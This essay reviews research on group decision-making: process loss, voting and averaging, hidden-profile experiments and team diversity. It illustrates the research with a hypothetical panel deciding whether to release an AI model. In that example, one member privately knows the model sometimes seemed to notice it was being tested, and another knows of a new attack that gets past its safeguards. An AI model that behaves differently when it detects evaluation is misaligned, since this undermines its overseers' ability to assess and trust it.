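# Why interdisciplinary teams underperform the sum of their members, and what groupthink and the Abilene Paradox mean for decisions about AI risk

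## What a team is measured against

An interdisciplinary team is a group of people from different fields who must produce a joint judgement or product. Suppose a company has finished training an AI model and asks a machine-learning researcher, a security specialist, a biologist and a lawyer whether it is safe to release. The researcher knows how the company tested the model and what those tests can miss. The security specialist knows what an attacker could do with it, the biologist knows which laboratory steps still stop an amateur from growing a pathogen, and the lawyer knows what the company has promised regulators. After a week, they must give the company a single recommendation.

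Together, the four know far more about the question than any one of them does, but their recommendation may not reflect that knowledge. Mayo and Woolley (2016), in *Teamwork in Health Care*, describe the same problem in hospitals, where teams from several professions have access to more knowledge than any one person but often fail to use it. Psychologists and management scholars have argued for more than half a century about why this happens. Two of their explanations have become common phrases: groupthink, in which a close-knit group suppresses its doubts, and the Abilene Paradox, in which a group does what none of its members wanted.

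Before asking why teams underperform, one has to say what they underperform. "Worse than the sum of its members" sounds like a measurement, but it means nothing until someone picks a yardstick, and researchers use at least four:

- The average member. Feld and Grofman define a group's average competence as the mean of its members' competences. This is also how well the group would do if it drew one member by lot and let that person decide.
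- The best member, meaning whoever turns out to have been most accurate.
- A mechanical combination of separate judgements. Everyone answers alone, nobody discusses anything, and someone averages the numbers or counts the votes.
- Everything the members know between them, meaning the answer a competent reasoner would reach with all of their information on one desk.

Psychologists say a group shows weak synergy when it beats its average member. Strong synergy has two definitions. *When None of Us Perform Better than All of Us Together* (Meslec, Curşeu and colleagues, 2014) requires the group to beat its best member, while *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026), a study of teams of AI agents, also counts a tie. A team that identifies its expert and adopts that person's answer therefore has strong synergy only under the looser definition.

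The same team can look fine or poor depending on whether it is compared with its average member or its best. Meslec and colleagues had 48 small groups of students rank twelve objects by their usefulness after a plane crash. The groups scored about the same as their average member (0.2 points lower) but 5.5 points below their best.

The best member is a harsher standard than it looks, because nobody knows beforehand who that will be. If five equally skilled people each get 70% of yes-or-no questions right, the top scorer on a ten-question test will average about 8.6, purely by luck. A team that scores 8 would count as having failed to match its best member, even though all five are equally skilled. The comparison is fair when one person really does know more and the others could have worked out who.

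Combining judgments mechanically requires no such hindsight, because no one has to know who judges well. The standard example is Francis Galton's ox. *The Wisdom of Small Crowds* (2012) recounts that nearly 800 people at a fair guessed the animal's dressed weight, and the median guess was nine pounds off.

Combining answers is different from combining knowledge. Suppose the machine-learning researcher knows that the biology tests ran with the model's web search switched off. The security specialist knows that customers will have web search from the first day. The biologist knows that a protocol amateurs used to lack has recently appeared online. Each fact is harmless by itself, so all three would vote for release. Only someone who hears all three facts can see that the company tested the wrong configuration. *Information-Pooling in Wisdom of Crowds Judgments* (Hastie, Burrows and Xia, 2016)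 distinguishes averaging and voting, which reduce errors, from discussion, which can pool information and so give the group more premises to reason from.

They also describe cases where discussion helps little. People looking at a jar of beans all have the same evidence, so they have nothing to pool, and discussion also cannot help a group in which nobody knows much about the question. Their closest example to an ideal case for discussion is asking students who know different parts of Chicago's elevated railway how many stations it has. The release panel is much more like the students than the people around the jar. It exists because its members know different things, which is why members' combined knowledge is the yardstick that matters most for interdisciplinary teams. It is also the hardest yardstick to apply, because nobody knows what a real panel could have concluded from everything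 its members know, whereas a psychologist running an experiment knows this from having written the clues and dealt them out.

### Process loss

The usual way to write down the shortfall comes from the psychologist Ivan Steiner:

actual productivity = potential productivity − process losses

Potential productivity is what the team could achieve, given the task and what its members bring to it. Process loss is the part of that potential lost when they work together, and Steiner divided it into losses of coordination and losses of motivation. The panel suffers a coordination loss if two members examine the same risk while nobody examines another, or if the biologist's finding arrives after the lawyer has drafted the conclusion. It suffers a motivation loss if each member skims the long technical annex, assuming somebody else has read it properly. Psychologists call this loss of motivation social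 loafing, and *Making better decisions in groups* (Bang and Frith, 2017) traces it to the belief that one's own contribution is dispensable or that nobody can identify it.

The formula has no term for gains. Hackman (1998) recalls in *Why Teams Don't Work* that when Steiner presented it in a graduate course, he thought it needed one for the things people achieve together that none of them could have achieved alone, but he came to think the evidence did not support adding one. A 1982 review by Hill found support for process loss but also some signs of process gain. One possible source of gain is the Köhler effect, which Bang and Frith describe, in which people work harder on some tasks in a group than alone, apparently because they do not want to be the group's weakest link.

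Some of this disagreement may again come from measuring teams against different standards. Researchers have to calculate a team's potential because they can't observe it, and the size of the loss depends on how they do so. A panel that puts the three facts about web search together has made a gain if potential means the best member's score, but has only avoided a loss if it means everything the members knew. The formula is useful for keeping track of losses, but it does not explain anything until someone says which losses occurred and why.

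### Questions with no answer to point to

How much a team loses depends heavily on its task. In *The Task Space*, an experiment with 1,231 participants across 20 tasks, groups ranged from three times worse than the best individual to 60% better. One distinction between tasks bears directly on AI risk. Levine and Smith (2013), in *Group Cognition*, credit the psychologist Patrick Laughlin with the most influential version, which separates tasks that have a demonstrably correct answer, such as algebra problems, from judgemental tasks, such as jury decisions, where the group succeeds by reaching agreement. Most real problems lie somewhere between the two.

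Laughlin and a colleague, Alan Ellis, also set out four conditions that make an answer demonstrable. The group must agree on a system for solving the problem and have enough information to solve it within that system. Someone must be able and willing to show the others the solution, and the others must know enough to recognise that it is correct. When all four conditions hold, the group can get the answer right even if only one member solves the problem.

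The release panel meets these conditions for some questions but not others. If the security specialist says that a certain prompt gets past the model's safeguards, she can type it in while everybody watches. Whether the model is safe to release is harder to demonstrate. The biologist and the lawyer do not share a method for answering that question, and the information is incomplete, since even a hundred failed attacks do not prove that the model has no weaknesses. Even an answer that is demonstrable within one field may not be demonstrable to this panel. A virologist could check the biologist's reasoning, but the lawyer has to take it on trust. The differences in training that make a mixed team worth assembling also make it harder for members to recognise when a colleague is right.

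Intelligence work is probably the closest established comparison. *Group Processes in Intelligence Analysis* (Hastie, 2011) describes judgement and estimation tasks, in which analysts merge several sources into a single estimate, such as the date by which Iran could launch a nuclear missile. Much of AI risk assessment involves the same kind of task.

Feedback is also slow, and sometimes it never comes. Suppose one adviser puts the chance of serious misuse in the first year at 2% and another puts it at 10%. If the year passes without incident, the company learns almost nothing about which of them to trust next time, because even the more cautious adviser gave that outcome a 90% chance. If the company holds the model back, it never learns what a release would have done. Bang and Frith observe that most decisions are made without immediate feedback, so this problem is not unique to AI. But a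 team that seldom finds out it was wrong has little chance to learn which of its members deserve more weight, or whether its way of working is any good.

### What voting and averaging can do

Nobody can score the panel directly, so it helps to know what a purely mechanical procedure would produce. Two small calculations give most of the answer.

The first benchmark is a majority vote. If five advisers each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 70% of the time, and their errors are independent, all five are right with probability 16.8%, exactly four with probability 36.0% and exactly three with probability 30.9%. The majority is therefore right about 84% of the time, well above any single member, even though the advisers have learned nothing from each other. The Condorcet jury theorem extends this result to larger groups. As the group grows, the probability that the majority is right approaches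 100%, provided that each member is right more than half the time and the errors stay independent. If each adviser is right only 40% of the time, voting lowers the accuracy of a group of five to about 32%.

If everyone copies the first speaker, the five votes reflect one opinion, and the panel's accuracy drops back to 70%. If only one member copies the first speaker and the other three stay independent, the majority is right about 78% of the time. If two members copy, the three identical votes always form a majority, so accuracy is already back to 70%.

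People with the same training who read the same reports tend to make the same mistakes even if they never meet or copy each other, so their judgments are not independent. Bang and Frith point out that asking them to work separately does not fix this. The risk of shared mistakes is one of the better arguments for mixing disciplines.

The arithmetic is even simpler for numerical estimates. Three advisers estimate how often a determined user can get past the model's safeguards. The true rate is 20%, and their estimates are 5%, 25% and 60%, which average 30%.

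| Estimate | Squared error (distance from 20%) | Squared distance from the average (30%) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 225 | 625 |
| 25% | 25 | 25 |
| 60% | 1,600 | 900 |
| Mean of the three | about 617 | about 517 |

The average is 10 points off, so its squared error is 100, which is exactly 617 minus 517. This holds for any set of estimates. Each person's error is the distance from their estimate to the group's average plus the distance from that average to the truth. Square this, take the mean over all the members, and the cross term disappears, because distances from an average always sum to zero. What remains is:

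squared error of the average = mean individual squared error − variance of the estimates

Variance is never negative, so on this measure the average cannot do worse than the typical member, and it ties only when everyone gives the same number. Averaging also keeps the group from being as wrong as its worst member, but the group will often be less accurate than its best member. The adviser who said 25% was 5 points off, while the average of 30% was 10 points off.

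The benefit of averaging has two limits. It is small when the advisers all err in the same direction. If the true figure is 20% and they estimate 40%, 50% and 60%, the average has a squared error of 900, against a mean of about 967 for the individuals. The guarantee that the combined estimate will do no worse than the average member also depends on equal weights. *When is a crowd wise?* (2014) gives the general condition under which a weighted combination beats a member picked at random, and lopsided weights can break it. If the adviser who said 60% gets four fifths of the weight and the other two split the rest evenly, the combined estimate is 57%, with a squared error of 1,369, which is a good deal worse than the average member's.

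In real discussions, people's influence depends on their rank, confidence and talkativeness, which Bang and Frith warn are unreliable guides to who is right. A team that talks can therefore do worse than an equally weighted average of its members' judgments made without discussion. But it can also reach conclusions that no average could, if the discussion brings out the right facts.

There are four competing explanations for why interdisciplinary teams so often underperform the sum of their members. The first is that members discuss only what they all already know, so a fact that only one person holds never reaches the decision. The second is groupthink, in which, according to Irving Janis, a cohesive group under stress wants agreement so much that it stops appraising the alternatives realistically. The third is Jerry Harvey's Abilene Paradox, in which the members all privately oppose a plan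 but go along with it because each thinks the others want it. The fourth is that discussion itself can push a group further in the direction it already leaned (group polarization) and can lead later speakers to follow earlier ones and ignore their own evidence (an information cascade).

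## Do mixed expert teams do worse than their members?

These explanations are needed only if mixed teams really do fall short, which is hard to test. The ideal study would take specialists from several fields, record what each would decide alone, have them decide together, and score every decision against a known correct answer. Few studies do all of this. Researchers who follow real specialists usually count a team's publications or ask its leaders how the project went, without recording what the members would have done separately. Those who do compare groups with individuals mostly recruit students or volunteers, who don't represent different professions.

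### Research projects that cross fields

Jonathon Cummings and Sara Kiesler did the best-known work on whether working across disciplines and universities hurts research. In *Collaborative research across disciplinary and organizational boundaries* (2005), they compared 62 projects funded by the US National Science Foundation. Projects with lead investigators from more universities were less well coordinated and reported fewer good outcomes, but projects that spanned more disciplines reported as many good outcomes as those that spanned fewer.

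*Coordination costs and project outcomes in multi-university collaborations* (Cummings and Kiesler, 2007), a larger study of 491 collaborations, had similar results. Projects did better when investigators divided up responsibility clearly and shared knowledge with one another. Projects with more universities did less of this and achieved less. This is evidence of process loss from spreading a project across institutions, but it does not show that a biologist and a computer scientist in the same building would have done badly.

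The mix of disciplines matters more in large groups. Cummings and colleagues (2013), in *Group Heterogeneity Increases the Risks of Large Group Size*, followed 549 research groups and compared their publications and citations before the project with those five to nine years later. Larger groups produced more, but each additional member added less when the group was more mixed by discipline or institution. Among multidisciplinary groups, those with 13 people published 42% less per researcher than those with five, according to Harvard Business Review's *Smaller, More-Homogeneous Research Groups Are More Productive per Researcher* (2013).

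The larger groups still published more in total, though much less per salary. If each member of a five-person group produces one unit of output, the group produces five. Thirteen people producing 0.58 units each make about 7.5, so the eight extra people add 2.5 units, or roughly a third of a unit each.

Other researchers have linked mixing disciplines to higher output. The National Research Council's *Enhancing the Effectiveness of Team Science* (2015) describes an analysis by Stvilia and colleagues of 1,415 experiments at the US National High Magnetic Field Laboratory, which found that teams with more disciplines published more. Its successor, the National Academies' *The Science and Practice of Team Science* (2025), cites a 2018 review and calls teams that cross disciplines, organisations or distances "particularly effective".

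These findings conflict less than they seem to, because a project can publish more while each person on it publishes less. The magnet laboratory may also have made coordination easier, since every team used the same facility. Nobody assigned scientists to these teams at random, so if researchers make the effort to work across fields mainly when a problem looks promising, mixed teams will look good partly because they picked good problems.

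### Experts whom the team does not use

Publication counts can't show whether a team used its members' abilities. Woolley, Gerbasi and colleagues (2008) tested this more directly in *Bringing in the Experts*. They gave teams an analytic problem and independently varied whether the team included members with expert-level ability in the mental skills the task needed and whether an intervention got members to plan together how to use their abilities. Experts improved the team's analysis only when the team also planned. Without planning, teams with experts did worse than teams without them.

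The most informative comparison is between the expert teams that planned and those that did not. Both had the same kinds of ability available, so the gap in their performance is about as direct a measure of process loss, in Steiner's sense, as one can get. The teams that planned did better because they were better at combining information on key parts of the problem. The "experts" were people with strong cognitive skills, not professionals with years in a field. The experiment therefore shows that a team can waste its members' ability, but it did not test whether specialists from different fields, such as a virologist and a lawyer, can understand each other.

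Woolley and Hackman saw something similar among professionals in Project Looking Glass, an exercise the CIA created after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Ferringer (2024) recounts it in *The Science of Teamwork in the Intelligence Community*. "Red teams" of engineers and scientists planned terrorist attacks, and "blue teams" of intelligence and law-enforcement officers from different agencies tried to anticipate them. The blue teams looked for outside expertise while overlooking their own. Two of them sent more than 150 requests for information in a week. One tracked its requests in a spreadsheet of over 20 pages, but its members hardly discussed what the answers meant. An observer noted that one man with extensive knowledge of a relevant subject seemed withdrawn, and that nobody was asking for his input.

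The red teams had similarly skilled members and did much better. They worked out what each person knew and deferred to whoever knew most. But they also had an easier job, because they had to plan one attack while the blue teams had to consider every possible one. The red teams also shared an identity as scientists and had spent a day immersed in the outlook of the group they were playing. The exercise therefore can't show that mixing agencies caused the blue teams' trouble. It does suggest that open-ended defensive work makes the trouble worse. A panel deciding whether to release an AI model does similar work, because it has to think of every way the model could cause harm.

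Adding experts does not usually hurt. Volmer and Sonnentag (2011) found that having experts on a team predicted better performance 12 months later, even after accounting for the team's average expertise. Some were experts in the task, and others were good at helping colleagues work together. Working teams have months to learn who is good at what, which may be why their experts helped even without an experimenter telling everyone to plan.

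### Groups that beat their best member

The best evidence against the idea that groups waste talent comes from Patrick Laughlin. In *Groups perform better than the best individuals on letters-to-numbers problems* (2006), he and his colleagues gave 760 students a code in which the letters A to J stood for the digits 0 to 9 in an unknown order. On each turn, the solver proposed a sum in letters, received the answer in letters, then guessed what one letter stood for and was told whether the guess was right. The aim was to work out the whole code in as few turns as possible.

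Suppose someone asks for A + B and the answer is CD. Two different digits can't add up to more than 17, so C must be 1. It is cleverer to ask for the sum of all ten letters. The digits 0 to 9 sum to 45, so the answer reveals the letters for both 4 and 5 in one turn. This kind of idea may occur to only one person, but everyone else can see at once that it works.

Laughlin and colleagues compared each group with the best of an equal number of people working alone. Groups of three, four and five needed fewer turns and asked more complex questions than the best individual, but groups of four and five did no better than groups of three. Pairs only matched the better of two individuals. The larger groups' results show strong synergy even on the stricter definition, and their members were ordinary students using no special procedure.

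In *Task complexity moderates group synergy*, Almaatouq and colleagues (2021) asked how far this extends. Their 1,200 participants assigned imaginary students to dormitory rooms, trying to satisfy as many preferences as possible without breaking rules about who could live near whom. The researchers made the task harder by adding students, rooms and rules, without changing anything else. Everyone first worked alone, then the researchers randomly assigned them to small groups or to more solo work.

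On simple versions, the most efficient individual beat the group. On complex versions, groups were as fast as the fastest individual and more efficient than the most efficient individual. Efficiency here means solution quality divided by time taken. Groups tried more solutions and explored more widely, but their solutions were not as good as those of the highest-scoring individuals. So even on complex versions, whether the group beat its best member depends on whether speed counts.

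The room task doesn't show that teams do better on hard problems in general. Participants could check every proposed change against a score, so complexity gave them more options to search without making good solutions harder to recognise. Deciding whether to release an AI model is also complex, but there is no such score for checking a proposed change to the safeguards. The uneven results in *The Task Space* are another reason not to assume that a result from one task will hold for another.

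Forecasting is closer to what risk assessors do. Between 2011 and 2013, a US intelligence research agency ran a tournament in which university groups competed to predict world events. According to Pharmacy Times' *Teams better than individuals at intelligence analysis, research finds*, the competitors were laypeople without access to classified records, and they answered 199 questions, such as whether Bashar al-Assad would stay in power in Syria. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers and colleagues, 2014) describes the winning entry, the Good Judgment Project, which randomly assigned forecasters to work alone or in online teams that could share information and argue about reasons. Team members made more accurate forecasts than those working alone. In *Superforecasting* (2015), Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner put the advantage at 23%.

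Because people were randomly assigned, this is strong evidence that discussion can improve judgement on questions where nobody can demonstrate the right answer. But the teams had two advantages over a release panel. Each member entered a separate forecast, so the team could produce an answer without anyone giving way, and events soon showed who had been right. The study also compared team members with people working alone, so it tests them against the average forecaster and doesn't show that a team would beat its own best member.

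Small groups that discuss a question can produce better estimates than the average of a very large crowd. Navajas and colleagues (2018) asked more than 5,000 people at a live event general-knowledge questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower, and then had them agree on answers in groups of five. The average of four groups' answers was more accurate than the average of everyone's original answers. Stafford, in *How to outsmart a crowd of 5000 people in 4 minutes*, finds the result compelling but would like another research team to replicate it, and notes that the groups had only one minute for discussion, which is not long for five people.

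Some groups may also be better than others at working together. Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010), in *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, gave nearly 700 people in small groups a range of tasks and found that groups that did well on one tended to do well on the rest. This general ability was only weakly related to the members' average intelligence. It was higher in groups where members were better at reading emotions from photographs of eyes, speaking turns were more equal, and more of the members were women.

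Bates and Gupta (2017), in *Smart groups of smart people*, found nearly the opposite. In three studies with 312 people, individual intelligence accounted for about 80% of the differences between groups, and turn-taking did not help. Riedl, Woolley and colleagues (2021) pooled 1,356 groups from 22 studies and again concluded that how a group collaborates matters more than its members' skill. The larger dataset favours Woolley's side, though she co-wrote the study. Her practical advice, which Ferringer passes on to intelligence officers, is to choose someone with moderate expertise and good social skills over the world's leading expert with no social skills. That seems too strong for a panel with only one biologist, because the other members' social skills can't make up for something she misses about pathogens.

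### Can diversity beat ability?

Lu Hong and Scott Page made an ambitious argument for mixed teams in 2004, claiming to prove that a randomly chosen group of problem-solvers can outperform a group of the best ones. Hastie calls Page's later book the most comprehensive research-based argument for the advantages of relevant diversity over raw expertise.

For example, a problem might have four possible solutions, worth 1, 2, 3 and 4 points. Ann can improve the 1-point solution to 3 points and the 2-point solution to 4, but gets stuck at 3. Bob can get from 1 to 2 and from 3 to 4, but gets stuck at 2. Together they can always reach 4, because each can improve the solution where the other gets stuck.

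| Starting solution | Ann, or two people like Ann | Bob | Ann and Bob |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 points | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 points | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 points | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Average | 3.5 | 3.0 | 4.0 |

Ann is better than Bob, but a second Ann adds nothing, while Bob adds half a point. Hong and Page's theorem generalises this under a few assumptions:

- Nobody ever makes a solution worse.
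- No single person reaches the best solution from every starting point.
- Wherever a solution falls short of the best, somebody in the population can improve it.

If we draw a very large pool of people at random from a limited number of types, the best type will turn up many times. A group of the top performers will therefore consist entirely of people of that type, who all get stuck in the same places. A random group of the same size, if big enough, will almost certainly include every type, so someone will always be able to improve on the current solution until the group reaches the best one.

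Hong and Page also ran simulations without such extreme duplication. Their agents searched for the highest of 2,000 random values arranged in a circle, each using a different rule for how far ahead to look. Teams of the ten best agents averaged about 92.6 out of 100, while teams of ten randomly chosen agents averaged about 94.5.

The mathematician Abigail Thompson criticized this work in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014). She argued that the theorem has almost no mathematical content because it assumes that different people can always improve on each other's work, then compares them with many copies of one person. She also gave a counterexample to the theorem as printed, which can fail when two solutions are equally good because people may switch between them without ever making progress. She argued that the random teams in the simulation succeeded because of randomness, which often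 helps in computer searches, and not because of diversity.

Daniel Kuehn (2017) replied that the mathematical gap leaves the main idea intact and is easy to close by assuming that no two solutions have exactly the same value. Daniel Singer, in *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability* (2019), answered the point about randomness by arguing that random selection helps in this model because it tends to produce a team with varied search rules. Both replies seem right, but neither shows that the theorem applies to real teams.

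Grim, Singer and colleagues (2019) found a more damaging limit when they reran the simulation with less random values. In the original, the quality of a solution was unrelated to the quality of its neighbours, so the best searcher on one problem had little advantage on the next. When they made neighbouring solutions more alike, skill carried over between problems, and teams of the best agents could win. Most professional expertise depends on such regularities. For example, a virologist is useful because she can apply some of what she learned from one virus to the next.

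The model also assumes that everyone can see the value of every solution, so when Bob improves on Ann's work, Ann accepts the improvement at once. The same condition made Laughlin's code-breakers so successful. Hong and Page themselves noted that people who see a problem differently may struggle to understand each other's solutions, and suggested that firms might want people who see a problem similarly but attack it differently. Interdisciplinary teams often combine people who differ in both ways, so they may find this condition especially hard to meet.

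### What happens when researchers average the studies

Meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, mostly find that diversity of training helps a little and demographic diversity hardly matters. The National Research Council summarises a 2011 meta-analysis by Bell and colleagues in which diversity of professional or departmental background had a correlation of 0.11 with team performance, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The correlation was 0.18 when the measure was innovation or creativity. Race and gender diversity had slightly negative correlations, and age diversity had none.

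The newest large analysis, *The relationship between team diversity and team performance* (Wallrich, Opara and colleagues, 2024), found an even weaker link between the two. It combined 2,638 results from 615 reports, found through a search in 13 languages.

| Kind of diversity | Mostly measured by | Correlation with performance |
|---|---|---|
| Job-related | Length of service, function | 0.042 |
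| Cognitive | Level of education, subject of degree | 0.020 |
| Demographic | Gender, age | 0.014 |

With a correlation of 0.042, a team with above-average job-related diversity has about a 51% chance of above-average performance, if both follow a bell curve. That advantage is too small for a manager to notice. Wallrich and colleagues found slightly better results for job-related and cognitive diversity on more complex tasks. Job-related diversity also looked more useful when people rated the team's performance than when researchers measured it objectively, so its good reputation may partly reflect people's impressions rather than better performance.

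The average is close to zero, but Wallrich and colleagues estimate that the true correlation for job-related diversity varies with the setting, mostly between −0.15 and 0.23. Also, 43% of their data comes from top management teams, which are a poor guide to panels of scientists.

These studies also compare mixed teams with more uniform ones rather than with their own members, so they don't directly measure how much a mixed team loses. But if adding disciplines adds relevant knowledge, we would expect it to improve performance by more than this. Either the extra knowledge is often irrelevant or teams often fail to use it.

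One possible reason is that people treat differences in training as differences between "us" and "them". Traylor, Dinh and colleagues analysed data from 38,304 teams and found more of this sorting in demographically diverse teams, but differences in profession can have the same effect. In Project Looking Glass, Ferringer recounts, a CIA analyst muttered that an FBI colleague knew and cared only about his badge and his gun. The National Research Council gives a milder example, in which two biologists and two physicists get along until they can fund only one doctoral student.

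There is little evidence on science teams themselves. The National Academies found few medium-sized or large studies of them, partly because funders seldom pay for such research and scientists are reluctant to take part. Their 2025 report relies heavily on research about other kinds of teams. They conclude that effective teams do not emerge naturally, and note that most scientists receive years of training in their discipline but little or no training in working with people outside it.

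### Where mixed teams fall short

Mixed teams probably don't usually do worse than their average member. Discussion helped the forecasters, and even Meslec's groups in the plane-crash exercise roughly matched their average member. Whether a team does as well as its best member depends mainly on whether that person can show the others that she is right. Laughlin's students could do this with arithmetic, but the release panel's biologist often has no such proof to show the lawyer.

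The shortfall is probably largest when a team is compared with its members' combined knowledge, on open-ended questions where nobody can check the answer. The 2008 experiment by Woolley and colleagues is the best direct evidence, because its expert teams used their ability only when someone made them plan. It is only one experiment, so I would not use it to estimate the typical loss.

 

Even when a mixed team does well, the time it takes matters. If five people spend a week reaching the answer that one of them had on Monday, they have used five people's time to match their best member. That can still be worthwhile when nobody could have known on Monday whose answer to trust, as is usually the case when a company is deciding whether to release a model. It is a poor use of time if the biologist's one important fact never comes up during the week, and psychologists have spent four decades studying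 how often that happens.

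## The view that teams fail to use what only one member knows

A team has the most to gain from talking when its members know different things. Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, put groups in that position and found that most of them chose wrongly. They asked American university students to pick the best of three imaginary candidates for student body president. Each profile contained 16 items, such as hobbies, grades and views on dormitory rules. Candidate A had eight good points, four bad ones and four neutral ones. B and C each had four good, four bad and eight neutral. Other students had rated the items beforehand, so A was "best" only in that he had more of what students generally wanted.

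Each student read the descriptions alone, privately named a favourite, handed the sheets back and wrote down everything they could remember. Groups of four then met to agree on a candidate. Afterwards, each student again named a favourite and listed what they remembered.

In some groups, every member read the full profiles. In the others, each member read only ten of the 16 items on each candidate, although the four members together had all of them. Stasser and Titus chose these partial descriptions to mislead. In one version, each student read all four of A's bad points but only two of his eight good ones. Each also read all four of B's good points but only one of his four bad ones. B therefore looked better to each student, and the group could have discovered the mistake if each member had mentioned the two good points they had read about A.

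Psychologists call this a hidden profile, a task in which a group can find the best option only by combining its members' unshared information. Information is shared if every member has it before the discussion and unshared if only one member does.

Among the 18 groups with full profiles, 83% chose A. Among the 38 groups with partial profiles, only 18% did, compared with the 33% expected by chance, even though the experimenters had warned everyone that other members might have different information. Discussion did not correct the mistake. Where every member's sheet favoured B, support for B rose from 61% before the discussion to 75% after it.

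Stasser and Titus expected disagreement to help, so in some groups they gave half the members descriptions that favoured B and the other half descriptions that favoured C. Only 12% of these groups chose A. Across both versions, seven groups correctly chose A, and all seven had started with at least two members who preferred it. After the discussion, members of the groups with partial profiles remembered more of the winner's good points, most of which they had read beforehand.

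### The release decision as a hidden profile

A panel deciding whether to release an AI model could face the same problem. Suppose all four members know three facts that favour release. The model passed the company's standard safety tests, outside testers attacked it for two weeks without finding anything serious, and a rival has sold a similar model for three months without a known incident. Each member also knows a different fact that favours delay. For simplicity, assume all seven facts carry equal weight.

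| Member | What only this member knows | Reasons for release | Reasons for delay | Prefers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning researcher | The model sometimes seemed to notice that it was in a test | 3 | 1 | Release |
| Security specialist | An attack published yesterday gets past the safeguards | 3 | 1 | Release |
| Biologist | The model gives good advice on a laboratory step where amateurs usually fail | 3 | 1 | Release |
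| Lawyer | The company promised a regulator one more test, which nobody has run | 3 | 1 | Release |
| All four together | All four facts | 3 | 4 | Delay |

Each member has reasoned correctly from what he or she knows, and all four would vote for release. Majority voting can't help, because everyone's evidence misleads in the same direction. The panel has to discuss all four private facts. If the lawyer says nothing, the other three members count three reasons on each side.

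Real cases can be worse than this one. The lawyer knows that the missing test is a reason to wait, but someone who knows only one of the three harmless-looking facts about web search may see no reason to mention it.

### Why a fact that one person knows goes unused

Part of the reason is plain arithmetic. Suppose each member who knows a fact has a probability p of mentioning it, whatever the others do. If n members know the fact, they all stay silent with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance that somebody brings it up is:

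probability of mention = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If each member independently has a 30% chance of mentioning a fact they know, a fact that only the biologist knows has a 30% chance of coming up. A fact that all four members know has a 76% chance (1 − 0.7^4).

| Chance that a member mentions a fact he or she knows | One member's private fact comes up | A fact known to all four comes up | All four private facts come up |
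|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | 76% | 1% |
| 50% | 50% | 94% | 6% |
| 70% | 70% | 99% | 24% |
| 90% | 90% | over 99.9% | 66% |

Even when each specialist has a 70% chance of speaking up, the panel hears everything it needs less than a quarter of the time, and this can happen without anyone being timid or dishonest.

If each member of a committee of ten again has a 30% chance of mentioning a fact they know, a fact that everybody knows comes up 97% of the time, while one that only the biologist knows still comes up 30% of the time. In *The Impact of Group Size on the Discovery of Hidden Profiles*, Tausczik and Huang studied online discussions with up to 32 participants and found that people did best in medium-sized groups. Larger groups tended to share more facts but had more trouble clearing up misunderstandings.

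A longer discussion should help bring out what only one member knows, because a group eventually runs out of shared facts to mention. Brodbeck, Kerschreiter and colleagues (2007) point out in *Group Decision-Making under Conditions of Distributed Knowledge* that groups often stop before then. Once members start comparing opinions and looking for a position they can all accept, they exchange fewer facts of any kind. A crowded agenda encourages this. In an experiment by Gigone and Hastie in which groups made an average of 36 decisions in 56 minutes, members mostly traded opinions.

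A team may also give little weight to a fact that only one member knows, even after that member mentions it. When the researcher mentions the outside testers, three colleagues nod because they have read the same report. When the biologist describes her laboratory step, nobody else can confirm it. Brodbeck and colleagues describe experiments in which people valued information more if other members could confirm it, and others in which people trusted what they already knew over what a colleague told them. Both habits favour shared facts. Some of this scepticism is sensible, since a claim that four people can confirm is less likely to be wrong than a claim from one person. But it means that the biologist has to work harder than the researcher to be believed, even when her fact is better established.

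A member who mentions something only she knows may also lose a little standing. According to *The Collective Preference for Shared Information*, group members may think one another more capable when they mention things everybody already knows. Somebody who is unsure of her standing therefore has a reason to repeat those things instead.

People also hold on to their first preference. Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt (2003), in *Preference-consistent evaluation of information in the hidden profile paradigm*, showed this by testing people individually. Each participant first received misleading information about job candidates and then read a record of a discussion in which the members had exchanged every fact. Nobody could withhold anything or push for a quick agreement, yet most participants still failed to find the best candidate. A second experiment traced the failure to participants giving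 more credit to facts that fitted the choice they had already made.

This result limits what better sharing can achieve. If the panel's members have each decided for release before they meet, sharing every fact may not change their minds, because they judge new reasons to delay more harshly than the reasons they already had to go ahead. Initial disagreement seems to reduce this effect. Brodbeck and colleagues cite a 2005 experiment in which groups with differing first preferences chose better than unanimous ones, even when nobody began by favouring the right option. That conflicts with what Stasser and Titus found in their divided groups, so the benefit of disagreement probably depends on the task.

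### Paying people to get it right

The students may not have cared who became an imaginary president. Lightle, Kagel and Arkes, in *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, tested this by paying for good choices. They replaced the descriptions with ratings, so a candidate's age or military service was marked positive, neutral or negative. Each member earned a dollar for every positive rating of the candidate the group chose and lost 50 cents for every negative one. All members therefore had the same goal and knew exactly how to work out which candidate was best.

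Groups found the best candidate in 2 of 18 attempts when they had to rely on memory, and in all 12 attempts when members could bring their information sheets into the room. The rounds with sheets always came last, so practice may have helped a little, but hardly enough to explain such a large difference.

The sampling formula shows how much memory the task demanded. In one of the rounds, the best candidate had eight good points, each known to one member, and four bad points known to all. His rival had four good points known to all and four bad points, each known to one member. Let p now stand for the chance that a member remembers a given item, and let q = 1 − (1 − p)^4 be the chance that at least one of four members remembers a shared item. If the group pools everything it remembers, the best candidate comes out ahead on average when:

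8p − 2q > 4q − 2p

This simplifies to p > 0.6q, which requires members to remember at least 58% of what they read. They remembered about 33%, so even a perfectly open and fair-minded group would usually have picked the wrong candidate.

Lightle and colleagues then cut the number of characteristics from 16 to seven. Members now remembered 85% of them correctly, which should have let groups find the best candidate 78% of the time, but they found it only 35% of the time. This was much better than the 5% of individuals who had preferred the best candidate before talking, but no better than guessing. Groups did use what they heard, but the checklists they filled in during the discussion contained errors, and 93% of groups chose the candidate who scored highest, or tied for highest, on those checklists.

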